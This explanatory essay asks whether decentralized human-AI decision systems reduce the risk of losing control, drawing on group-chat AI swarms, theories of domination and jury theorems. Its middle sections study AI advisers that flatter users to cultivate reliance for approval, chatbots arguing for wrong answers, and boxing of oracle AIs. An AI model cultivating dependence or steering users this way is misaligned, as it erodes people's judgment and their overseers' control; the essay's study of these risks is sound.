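# Does decentralizing human-AI decision systems reduce the risk of losing control?

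## The claim and the terms it depends on

People increasingly make decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), and they can divide the work in different ways. In one arrangement, a single AI system gathers the information, chooses a course of action and carries it out. In another, AI systems only make suggestions, and many people each decide for themselves what to do about them. Some researchers argue that the second arrangement is safer because thousands or millions of people could each reject a faulty or hostile AI's suggestions, and nobody could gain control of the whole system by taking over one central machine.

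The danger is loss of control, a state in which AI systems operate outside human control and there is no clear way to regain it. The remedy, in its purest form, is a suggestion-only system, in which the AI can recommend actions but only a person can take them. A program that gives a doctor a list of likely diagnoses is suggestion-only, but it would no longer be if it also had the authority to order the drugs.

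### A working example

The technologist Louis Rosenberg has been building systems of roughly this kind since 2014, when he founded the company Unanimous AI. He made the safety argument for them in a 2023 essay for VentureBeat. He argued that AI companies trying to instil human values in their models cannot predict how well their methods will hold up over time, and he worried that their efforts could create a false sense of security. His "safer path" to superintelligence, meaning problem-solving ability well beyond that of any individual human, is to link large groups of people so that together they outperform every member. Human values would be present at every level because people take part at every level. He calls the goal collective superintelligence. An earlier VentureBeat essay made much the same case for the technique's forerunner, which pooled people's judgments without conversation.

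The practical obstacle is that conversation works poorly in large groups. It works best among four to seven people, and according to Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, it breaks down into a series of monologues at ten to twelve. His software therefore splits a crowd into small chat rooms and adds an AI agent to each one. The agent runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. It summarizes the discussion in its room and passes the main points to other rooms, where an agent presents them as if it were another participant. An argument made in one room can thus reach hundreds of people in others. These relay agents add no outside information, but by design they adjust their wording and emphasis to convey how strongly the first room felt. A later version adds a second type of agent that contributes its own facts and arguments.

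In the first test of the system's accuracy, 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023, *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*). The jar held 659, and participants chose from ten possible answers. In one run, everyone filled in a survey alone. In the other, the software split them into 47 linked groups of five or six, who had four minutes to debate the answer by text. The average individual missed the true count by 361 gumballs, an error of 55%. GPT-4, given the same photograph, missed by 279 (42%). The mean of the survey answers missed by 163 (25%), and the linked groups missed by 82 (12%).

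That is a good result, but the evidence for it is limited. All three authors worked at Unanimous AI, and the experiment covers one crowd and one jar. The reported significance test compares the linked groups with the average individual. That test is easy to pass, because the error of a plain mean can never exceed the average error of the people in it. The comparison with the survey mean is more informative, but it rests on a single question. Software computed the final figure as an average of the ten answers, weighted by how strongly it rated the conversation as favouring each one. No person or group announced that figure, and the participants did not see it while they talked.

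*Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with more questions. Groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans discussed 50 professional games for five minutes each and forecast them against the bookmakers' handicap, which makes each game roughly a coin toss. The groups got 62% right. Guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

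Both studies measure accuracy, not how well such a system resists deliberate manipulation. A test of resistance could have a third of the relay agents, say, overstate the support for high counts, then measure how far the answer moves and whether anyone in the rooms notices. The 2025 chapter asserts that the design keeps humans in control because contributions from AI agents spread only if people find them worth repeating. But this is an inference from the design, and the chapter leaves the protection of human agency to future work. Its closest evidence is a fantasy-baseball study in which 87% of participants agreed that facts from the AI agents had made their decisions stronger, but people can welcome advice whether or not they are in control.

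### What counts as losing control

Loss of control can happen suddenly, as when an AI system evades oversight, acquires computing power or money, and resists being shut down. It can also happen slowly, as people hand over one task after another until they can no longer take them back, which is called gradual disempowerment. The slow kind is a harder problem for suggestion-only systems, because it can happen even if every AI does what it is told.

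Definitions of this sort lean on the word "control" without explaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, try to fill the gap. Control, on their account, is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. (Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it.) They list four things that whoever is in control must have:

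- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- parts whose own goals fit well enough with the goals of the whole.

People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, for example, the courts stop working as intended. A group can also be in control without a central leader. Chin and colleagues give the example of the mathematicians who published together under the name Nicolas Bourbaki. They set out in the 1930s to rebuild their subject rigorously, and a common ideal held them together.

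One concept of losing control is deliberately broad. It includes losses that people have experienced for a very long time, and they can often regain the control they lose. The narrower definition, which requires losing control with "no clear path to regaining it", covers the cases that worry safety researchers most. The broader account's practice of specifying whose control is in question, and over what, applies to these cases too.

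A hypothetical case helps to distinguish loss of control from related concepts. In one country, a million wheat farmers take seed advice from the same app, which cannot buy or sow anything itself. Without the app's advice, half would sow variety A and half variety B. One spring, the company behind the app changes a setting so that it recommends A to everyone, and one in ten of the farmers who would have sown B switches to A. Those 50,000 switches leave 550,000 farmers sowing A and 450,000 sowing B, although nobody has overruled any of them.

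If A yields badly, the country has made an error, but it hasn't lost control, because the farmers can go back to B next spring. People in full control make errors constantly. A wrong gumball count is also just an error. People can also lose control of a system that gives accurate answers for years, if nobody keeps the means to change it once it starts to fail.

The app has influenced farmers, which need not be bad. A farmer who switches because the app reported a good field trial has learned something, and advice that never changed anyone's mind would be worthless. But the nationwide change is better described as steering, which happens when a shared influence on many separate choices shifts collective outcomes in one direction. Steering is hard for farmers to notice because each knows about only one farm, and the evidence is in the national totals.

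The company's position would deserve attention even if it had never touched the setting. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, describes a person who finds every door open but has a doorkeeper standing by who could shut any of them at will. In his view, that person is not free, however kind the doorkeeper is. Pettit calls this domination, meaning one party's standing ability to impose its will on another, whether or not it uses that ability. He counts misleading someone about an option as a way of hindering the choice, alongside removing the option or attaching a penalty to it. His account therefore bears on suggestion-only systems, since an adviser can mislead without having any power to act. A company that can slant its advice at will, with nobody in a position to check it, holds something like the doorkeeper's power even while its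 advice is honest. How much power it holds depends on how easily the farmers can test the app's advice or turn to someone else.

Philosophers disagree about who or what can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes the standard view in Pettit's tradition, that only agents can, and a rival view that social structures can too. One of its examples is a warehouse where an algorithm sets workloads and cuts workers' hours, and the workers cannot contest it. The entry also discusses an old puzzle. Any crowd could in principle gang up on any individual, so if that possibility alone counted as domination, everyone would be dominated all the time. The usual reply is that a group dominates only when it is organized to act together, or when its members are ready to join in and expect one another to do so. This reply favours decentralization, because scattered parties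 pose no such threat. But shared software, such as the programs many landlords use to set rents, might make scattered parties ready to act together, and the reply would then no longer support decentralization.

None of this yet amounts to loss of control in the seed case, because people at the company can still change the setting back. Losing control would take several further changes. Merchants would stop stocking B because demand had fallen, and farmers would forget how to judge seed. An AI would take over the breeding and supply as well as the advice, and eventually no one at the company or in the government would understand it well enough to alter it. Farmers could still ignore the app, but the seed it recommends would be the only seed available.

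### Five layers

The seed system has a million choosers and one adviser, so we can only judge whether it is decentralized by looking at one part at a time. A layer is decentralized when no single party controls it, and a decision system has at least five layers to consider.

| Layer | The invented seed app | The gumball test |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: who supplies it? | One company | 47 AI agents, all on one company's platform |
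| Choice: who decides? | A million farmers | 241 people |
| Combination: how do many choices become one result? | The sowings simply add up | The company's software weighs the chat and computes a number |
| Rules: who writes them? | The company | The researchers, all at the company: ten answers, four minutes, rooms of five or six |
| Stopping: who can halt or change the system? | The company; a farmer can only quit the app | The company; a participant can only drop out |

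In both cases, choice is spread across many people, while advice, rules and stopping are centralized. That is no cause for alarm in a four-minute guessing game, but "241 people decided" describes only one of five layers.

Combination can involve much more than the arithmetic it can resemble, which makes it easy to overlook. In a 2026 essay for VentureBeat, Rosenberg describes a later demonstration in which 110 people in 24 linked groups spent ten minutes discussing which Super Bowl advertisement had been the most effective and put forward 54 candidates. The software then ranked all 54 by the support it had detected and wrote a paragraph giving the group's reasons, which opens "Our collective perspective is". The summary may well be fair, and an advertiser has little reason to care who wrote it. If the subject were a town budget, though, whoever wrote the instructions for the summary would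 have considerable power over what the town appeared to think.

A similar point about advice applies to the relay agents. Rosenberg plausibly claims that his design limits the influence of loud and high-status people, because a domineering participant can sway only the few others in the same room, and the other rooms must be persuaded without that person present. Some of that influence passes to the relays, which carry every idea that travels between rooms and choose what to emphasize. An instruction that slightly biased the relays would affect all 47 rooms at once.

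### The argument

The case for decentralization has several authors, who lean on different parts of it. Assembled, it looks like this:

1. Advice that people can refuse leaves them in control.
2. The errors of many deciders cancel out.
3. No single party can capture the whole of a decentralized system.
4. Several AI systems check one another.
5. A distributed system is easier to correct when it goes wrong.
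6. Therefore a decentralized human-AI decision system carries a lower risk of loss of control than a centralized one.

The premises belong to different layers. The first is about choice, the second is about combination, and the third applies to every layer, especially the rules. The fourth, which the engineer Eric Drexler has developed into a proposal of his own, is about advice, and the fifth is about stopping. Taken literally, the second premise is a claim about accuracy. It supports a claim about safety only if a deliberate push on the crowd cancels out as ordinary errors do. Independent mistakes about gumballs cancel out because they fall both above and below the truth, whereas a deliberate push moves guesses in one direction.

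Rosenberg relies mostly on the first two premises, and his proposal distributes choice. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, starts from feedback. In a November 2025 talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette article *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he argued that digital systems become dangerous when they are separated from people, because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable. He regards corporations, democracies and religions as existing superintelligences, since they do things no individual can, and wants AI to extend such collectives. One of his examples is Japanese factories after the Second World War, where workers given well-chosen information about the wider production process could improve their own step in it. This is closest to the fifth premise, that people throughout a system notice and correct faults.

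Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, proposes a different kind of decentralization. He wants to run AGI on a worldwide network of computers with no central owner. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he argues that such a network would let thousands of independent observers watch the system and allow rapid collective repair, while a company's AI is accountable to shareholders and a state's to the state. That covers the third and fifth premises, but the AI he describes is not suggestion-only, and he expects much of its safety to come from making its reasoning open to inspection. He is also building the network he recommends, so his concessions are worth noting. He writes that decentralization is not automatically safe, because it rules out some failures but makes others possible. If votes are weighted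 by stake, the participants with the largest stakes can capture the network, and he calls the capture of governance an unsolved problem.

*All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory by someone who works on AI safety, makes a more political version of the claim. It holds that "no one entity should be in charge", including the AI itself. Its model is the American system of checks and balances, which has not depended on presidents being virtuous. The post also recognizes that concentration could be the default, because more capable AI has so far come from more computing power, data and energy, which only a few parties can afford. That strengthens the case for decentralization, but it is equally a reason to doubt how much of it will survive at the advice layer, whether or not choice stays decentralized.

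Defenders of "decentralization" want to decentralize different things, and evidence for one version does not automatically support another. This difference also raises a general doubt about the argument. If many people make the decisions but the same source influences them all, several premises weaken together. Each person can refuse the advice, but enough accept it to change the overall result. Their errors go in the same direction, so they do not cancel out. Whoever controls the adviser can influence the whole system, and AI systems with a common origin may miss the same faults in one another.

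Rosenberg has put part of this doubt more sharply than most critics. His January 2026 essay warns about AI assistants in glasses and earbuds that will see what their wearers see and advise them all day (Rosenberg, 2026). He says that a bicycle's rider stays in charge, but a conversational assistant adjusts what it says to how its user responds, and in that feedback loop "we don't know who is steering": the user, the AI or the company that deployed it. He would bar such assistants from trying to talk people into anything they had not asked for help with. The assistants he describes are mostly suggestion-only, so he evidently does not believe that the power to refuse is enough when one assistant advises one person. His two positions are compatible if talking with other people protects against the assistant's influence. It may, but the gumball test did not measure that.

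The argument's conclusion is comparative, which works in its favour. Even if a company can steer a million farmers through an app, it does not follow that the farmers would be safer under a central system. A ministry that could order every farm to sow variety A could do in one decision what the app could not do in years, because nobody could refuse. But the order would be on record, and a court or legislature would know whom to hold responsible.

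## Whether advice that can be refused leaves people in control

The argument for decentralization assumes that people stay in control as long as they can refuse the advice. The simplest test of this is one person with one adviser, leaving aside for now the way that sharing an adviser makes people's decisions more alike. That person is free to reject any single suggestion, but after a year of finding the advice good, they may not reject it when it is bad.

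### An AI that only answers questions

Safety researchers were discussing suggestion-only AI long before chatbots became useful. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", a machine more intelligent than people, with possibly flawed goals, that can only answer questions. Making such a machine safe in general had proved harder than expected, so they asked how much it would help to deny it any other means of acting. Researchers call this approach boxing because it restricts the machine's output without changing its internal workings.

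They thought even this narrow design presented considerable challenges. The most important worry here is that someone will act on the oracle's answers. If an oracle can persuade its reader to send money or switch on a second machine, it can act through that reader.

That worry stayed informal for a long time. Oberman (2026) built a mathematical model of it in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

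### How reliance grows in the model

The person and the adviser interact in rounds. In each round *t* the adviser sends a message, *m*, and the person's affairs move from one state, *x*, to the next:

x(t+1) ~ (1 − ε(t)) T₀(· | x(t)) + ε(t) D(· | x(t), m(t))

The sign ~ means that the next state is drawn at random from the mixture on the right. T₀ gives the probability of each next state when the person acts alone, and D gives the probability when the person follows the message. The influence coefficient, ε, is the probability that the person follows the message. In the invented seed app example, a farmer acting alone has a 0.5 chance of sowing variety A. If the app recommends A and ε is 0.1, the chance becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, which gives the 550,000 farmers out of a million.

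If ε stayed at 0.1 forever, an inspector could measure it once and go home. Oberman's second equation lets it move:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

δ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the current message builds reliance. η is zero for a plain, useful answer and higher for a flattering message that leaves the person readier to defer next time. The factor 1 − ε slows growth as ε nears 1. If ε starts at zero and η is 0.01 in every round, with no fading, ε reaches about 0.10 after ten rounds and 0.63 after a hundred. If reliance also fades, ε levels off at η/(η + δ).

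Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee themselves whatever the adviser says, which quantifies Pettit's idea of domination. Suppose a person would do a hard task, A, every round if left alone, but an adviser can get them to do an easy alternative, B, with probability ε. If A is worth 1 to them and B is worth nothing, they can guarantee themselves only 1 − ε per round. This holds even if the adviser always recommends A and does no damage, because the person might follow the adviser if it switched to B. Oberman proves that a higher ε never improves the guarantee, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. A chatbot that can write any text meets that condition.

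### Why an adviser might build reliance

In the model, the adviser seeks the user's approval, which it earns each round by sending one of two kinds of message. One kind answers as helpfully as possible and builds no reliance. The other cultivates reliance but is slightly less useful, which lowers immediate approval by *c*. Reliance adds αε to the approval of every message, on the assumption that people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and rate it higher. Cultivating reliance therefore lowers approval now but raises it a little in every later round.

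Whether the investment pays depends on the adviser's patience, γ, which is the weight it puts on the next round's approval relative to this round's. Cultivating pays only if γ is above

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

Oberman works an example with α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading. One cultivating message at the start loses the adviser 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.95 the later gains add up to 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.19, nearly twice the initial loss. The adviser keeps cultivating until there is too little headroom for another message to gain more than it loses. In a relationship with no end date, the formulas give a stopping point of about ε = 0.47, reached after 64 rounds. At γ = 0.99 the stopping point is about 0.90.

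If each relationship ends after a fixed number of rounds and reliance returns to zero before the next one begins, the adviser does best to cultivate only when sessions last at least 16 rounds. In a 15-round session, a cultivating message in the first round adds 0.097 to the adviser's reward over the 14 later rounds, slightly less than the reward lost by sending it. A sixteenth round raises the gain to 0.102, which exceeds the loss. The two are equal at 15.6 rounds.

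The adviser's incentive changes at 16 rounds, but serious influence takes much longer. In the 16-round session, only the first message is worth sending, and it raises ε from 0 to 0.01. Still, the same adviser, with the same rewards, cultivates reliance only in long sessions, so a developer who tests it only in short ones will not see the problem.

### What three safeguards limit

Oberman compares three ways of keeping such an adviser safe.

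| Safeguard | Removes the incentive to cultivate? | Limits what the person can lose from now on? | Undoes past steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time check before launch | No | No | No |
| Fixed cap on influence | Only if the cap is very tight | Yes | No |
| Regular memory reset | Yes, if sessions are short enough | Not in general | No |

The one-time check certifies that ε is low at launch and that no single message can shift the person's behaviour by more than ε. The second condition is true by definition, because ε is the share of behaviour that a message can shift. The first may be true at launch, but the conversations then change ε.

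A cap holds ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. A hospital might try to approximate one by having doctors settle most cases before they see the program's opinion. The cap limits the guaranteed value a person can lose to the capped ε divided by (1 − γ)², but even a small cap can allow a large loss. At γ = 0.95, the most a person could have to lose is worth 20, so a cap of 1% limits the loss to 4, while a cap of 5% does not rule out losing everything. These are worst cases, and in the simple choice between A and B, the loss from an ε of 5% is only 5%. Oberman also concedes that any institution enforcing a cap consists of people who use AI themselves, so the cap may not stay as independent of the adviser as the mathematics requires.

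A reset works by ending the relationship before an adviser can exploit the trust it has cultivated. It doesn't limit how much trust a user brings to the first round, or how quickly a charming adviser can build more. It is also hard to carry out, because clearing a chatbot's memory doesn't clear its user's habits. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier sessions or had a profile of the user, and others started afresh each day. How competent and useful the chatbot seemed, and how close people felt to it, depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it knew anything about them. If the same is true of reliance, clearing the chatbot's memory would leave most of that reliance in place.

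Neither a cap on the adviser's influence nor a reset between sessions undoes harm the advice has already done. Oberman shows this with a world that has a good state and a bad state, and no way back from the bad one. If the adviser's influence is capped at 5% and it pushes towards the bad state every round, the chance that the person is still in the good state after 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Resets don't help, because each new session gives the adviser another chance to push. A farmer who sells land on an app's bad advice does not get the land back when the app's memory is cleared.

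### What the model leaves out

These results depend on their assumptions, especially the approval bonus, α. Without it, an adviser has no reason to cultivate reliance, no matter how patient it is. The result therefore doesn't cover an adviser that earns nothing from approval, though such an adviser might steer people for other reasons. Oberman does not estimate α, c or η for any actual product. The figure of 15.6 rounds is an illustration, not a prediction about any chatbot on the market, and the proofs do not show how common cultivation is.

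The model also assumes that a cultivating message keeps the same power, apart from the shrinking headroom. Experiments suggest that people can instead come to resist such messages. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials in which researchers adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a social bond with its users. People liked the bond-seeking versions at first, but the appeal wore off with repeated exposure, and the most insistent versions provoked resistance. Participants warmed to the versions that avoided a relationship. Cultivating reliance through flattery may therefore get harder over time. The finding is less reassuring about a dry, useful adviser, which people could come to rely on even if it doesn't seek their reliance.

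The model represents compliance as a single number, whereas a person might follow a chatbot's recipes exactly and ignore its views on medicine. The model also omits people who use advice without obeying it, which is a more serious problem for the premise. For example, a driver who hears an odd instruction might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a route that is neither the suggested one nor the one they had planned. Advice that works well is meant to be used this way, but Oberman deliberately leaves this out. He shows that somebody who interprets the messages this way can guarantee themselves at least as much as somebody who doesn't. It is an open question whether their guarantee also shrinks steadily as ε rises.

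A high ε is also not yet loss of control, which requires that there be no clear way back. When reliance fades with disuse, a person can return to independence once the cultivating messages stop. That way back is lost if the world has reached a state that nobody can reverse, and it may also be lost if the person's own skill has decayed in the meantime, as the driver's has. Oberman mentions this decay but leaves it out of the model, and neither a cap nor a reset would prevent it. The model establishes a narrower point that still damages the premise as usually stated. A person can be free to refuse each message while steadily becoming less able to do without the adviser, and inspecting individual messages would not reveal this.

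### What people do in real conversations

Only observation can show whether anything like this happens outside the mathematics. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025 for *Who's in Charge?*. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. The models first screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical tasks, and then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

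The ratings covered three dangers: a conversation could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgment with the chatbot's, or take over actions that ought to express their own values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential because a transcript usually shows that something could go wrong, but not whether it did. More than 95% of the AI's ratings fell within one step of a human's in a comparison of the two.

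Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in ten thousand conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

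In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and often acted on it. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that did not reflect their own values. Many of these users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the chatbot and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound, because people who regret following advice have no particular reason to come back and tell the chatbot.

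Most of these users asked for verdicts and scripts without being pressed to, accepted what they got, and rarely pushed back. In one pattern, people asked dozens of times in a single conversation for the exact words of their next romantic message and how many hours to wait before sending it. All of them could have refused the advice. This is a problem for the premise that being able to refuse advice leaves people in control, because that ability offers little protection to somebody who doesn't want to use it. But the wish to defer may be genuine, and the researchers acknowledge that their data could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

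The study also offers a partial check on Oberman's approval bonus. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The exceptions were conversations in which people had visibly acted against their own values, which rated well below average. Conversations in which people had come to believe something false still rated above average. A company that trained a chatbot directly on such ratings would be rewarding some of the behaviour that Oberman's model predicts.

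Companies generally train chatbots less directly, using scores from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. The researchers tested one such preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the response it scored highest from up to 32 candidates did not much change how often replies were disempowering. That model's scores therefore seem to give a chatbot little incentive to disempower users, but they don't reliably discourage it either.

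In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The chatbot, its users, or the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed, and the researchers could not separate these explanations.

The low overall rates support the premise, at least for one company's product in one week. But the study would have missed the driver with the route assistant. It looked at single conversations rather than following people over months, and it deliberately does not count losing a skill as disempowerment unless the skill is needed to see the world accurately or to act on one's values. Its example is sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite positioning. A slow rise in ε through thousands of harmless and mostly correct answers would barely show up in these figures.

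### How often people reject wrong advice

Experiments have an advantage over transcripts because the experimenter knows when the advice is wrong. Older experiments with human advisers favour the premise that people stay in control when they can refuse advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) summarizes research showing that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, when they would do better to average the two. Underrating good advice makes people less accurate, but it also makes them difficult to steer.

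Some people treat AI in the same way. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right three times out of four, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They were only somewhat more likely to reject wrong advice (about 39% of the time) than right advice (28%). Since right advice was more common, two-thirds of their overrides were mistakes. They made the right choice 64% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice.

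Those figures show a trade-off between accuracy and control, which the debate often treats as the same thing. A central system that simply carried out the AI's choices would have been more accurate than one that let people override them. But if the AI had begun giving bad advice, people would have rejected more than a third of it. Because accuracy is easier to measure than control, an employer who saw that two overrides in three were errors would have good reason to discourage overriding, and would be right to while the AI was working normally.

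People are more likely to comply with chatbots that argue their case. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot by text and answered them again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time for some students, half the time for others, and never for the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

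When students learned the correct answer after every conversation, 95% switched to the chatbot's answer on the fifth question if it had been right on the first four, and 61% did if it had been wrong on all four. When nobody told them the correct answers, the figures were 90% and 89%, so the four wrong answers made almost no difference. The students had little confidence on these questions, and many would have switched anyway (the researchers put the baseline at about 40%).

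In a later experiment with 420 students, the fifth question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, it talked 38% of students out of the right answer if it had been right on earlier questions and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than half the students in each group therefore kept the right answer, which is some of the better evidence for the premise, although the study mostly counts against it.

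With feedback, a chatbot with a record of errors succeeded only 21% of the time, but one with a perfect record succeeded 67% of the time. Feedback therefore protected people from an adviser that was usually wrong, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one that had always been right until then. Safety researchers worry more about the second kind, since an AI with bad intentions would have good reason to be useful until the stakes were high.

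In Oberman's example, the user at first ignores the adviser and then learns to follow it. Jones and colleagues found something closer to the reverse. Students relied heavily on the chatbot from the beginning, and their reliance fell mainly when they saw evidence of error. In Oberman's terms, ε started high and fell at different rates. An adviser that people already rely on has less need to cultivate their reliance. It can keep it by advising on matters where people seldom find out whether it was right, as is often the case with career choices, diets or quarrels with a sister.

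People can also refuse advice by declining to answer, and AI seems to reduce this kind of refusal most. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose details that the AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people with access to AI got 9.2% of the questions right, and people without it got 27.5%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale with access to AI.

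Some of those people must have given up a right answer that they had, or could have reached, for a wrong one. The design exaggerates the danger, though, because it uses questions that the adviser almost always gets wrong. Participants had little means of discovering this, and it is reasonable to trust a tool that usually works.

### Whether warnings, explanations or stakes help

A general warning doesn't seem to be enough to make refusal reliable. In the first experiments by Jones and colleagues, students were warned that the adviser might not always be correct and told to think critically, but around nine in ten still gave in when they had no feedback. The warning may have helped a little, since there was no group without it for comparison.

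An adviser's explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In the experiment with 420 students, a bare statement of the wrong answer persuaded 17%, and a conversation in which the chatbot could argue for it persuaded 42%. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications, but a capable chatbot can write a good justification for a false answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found no sign that richer displays made people better at telling right advice from wrong. From one version of the interface to another, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 68% to 77%, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 44% to 35%, though the fall could have been due to chance.

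A delay might help if people used it to think, but they may not. Students in the first chatbot experiment had up to five minutes for each conversation but used an average of 1.2. They had also committed to an answer before hearing any advice, a common recommendation for keeping one's own judgment, but most still changed it on the final question.

Financial incentives worked somewhat better. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for each correct answer, deducted ten for each wrong one and reminded them of this before every question, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 out of six questions, down from 5.3. They got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%, and declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People facing the same stakes without AI declined 41% of the time. The researchers conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to use their own judgment but leaves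 their capacity to do so intact. This matters for control because people can go back to using a capacity they still have. But we can't tell from a six-question film quiz whether that capacity would survive years of disuse.

Another remedy is to stop giving people advice before they decide. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes collecting a person's judgment and an AI's separately and then combining them, and reports that this improves accuracy. The AI can't persuade people to change their answers if they never see its advice. But they no longer make the final decision, because whoever writes the rule for combining the two judgments decides how much the human one counts.

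## Whether the errors of many deciders cancel out

If one person follows bad advice, the harm may go no further than that person. Another premise in the case for decentralization is that a crowd does better than its members because their different mistakes offset one another. Something like this happened in the gumball test, where the error of the mean survey answer was less than half the average participant's error. But the effect depends on people making their mistakes independently, which they may not do if they all consult the same adviser.

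### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the best-known result of this kind in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters are independent, so one voter being right makes the others no more or less likely to be right. Then a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time.

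The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people's votes can be dependent even when the people don't influence each other. Jurors who have never spoken to each other will still tend to err together if they all heard the same convincing liar testify. The lie is a common cause of their votes, and a secret ballot doesn't remove it. An AI adviser that a million people consult in private is also a common cause. Opinions can also spread from person to person, as in the model of voting in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), but a shared adviser correlates votes even among strangers.

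Looking separately at the trials in which the witness lied does not rescue the theorem. Within those trials, the jurors' remaining mistakes may well be independent, but each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger jury is more likely to convict the wrong person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "fundamental tension", because the facts that make independence plausible usually make competence implausible. It rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible, but still finds it plausible that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones. On this view, a group's decision cancels out the mistakes its members make independently, but not those with a common cause.

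Sharing a source can still make a group more accurate. If nine independent voters are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right only 62% of the time, so they would do better if they all followed one adviser who is right 90% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, following the adviser would make the group less accurate.

### How many deciders a crowd is worth

The cost of shared mistakes can be calculated. Suppose *n* people estimate some quantity. Their errors average out to zero over many questions, each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is *n* variances of σ² plus *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the group's average:

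σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of *m* independent people would have variance σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This *m* is the effective number of deciders, the number of independent people whose average would be as reliable as the group's. If ρ is zero, *m* equals *n*. If ρ is 0.1, *m* is 5.3 for ten people and 9.9 for a thousand. The denominator is always at least *n*ρ, so *m* can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten in this example.

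Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, worked out how much correlation a shared adviser creates. In this model, each voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise votes on their own judgment, so π has the same role as Oberman's influence coefficient, ε. If the leader is right as often as the voters are, the correlation between any two votes is π², because two votes have a common source only when both voters copy the leader. If a million farmers each follow the seed app with probability 0.1, their choices therefore have a correlation of 0.01, and they count as about 100 independent farmers.

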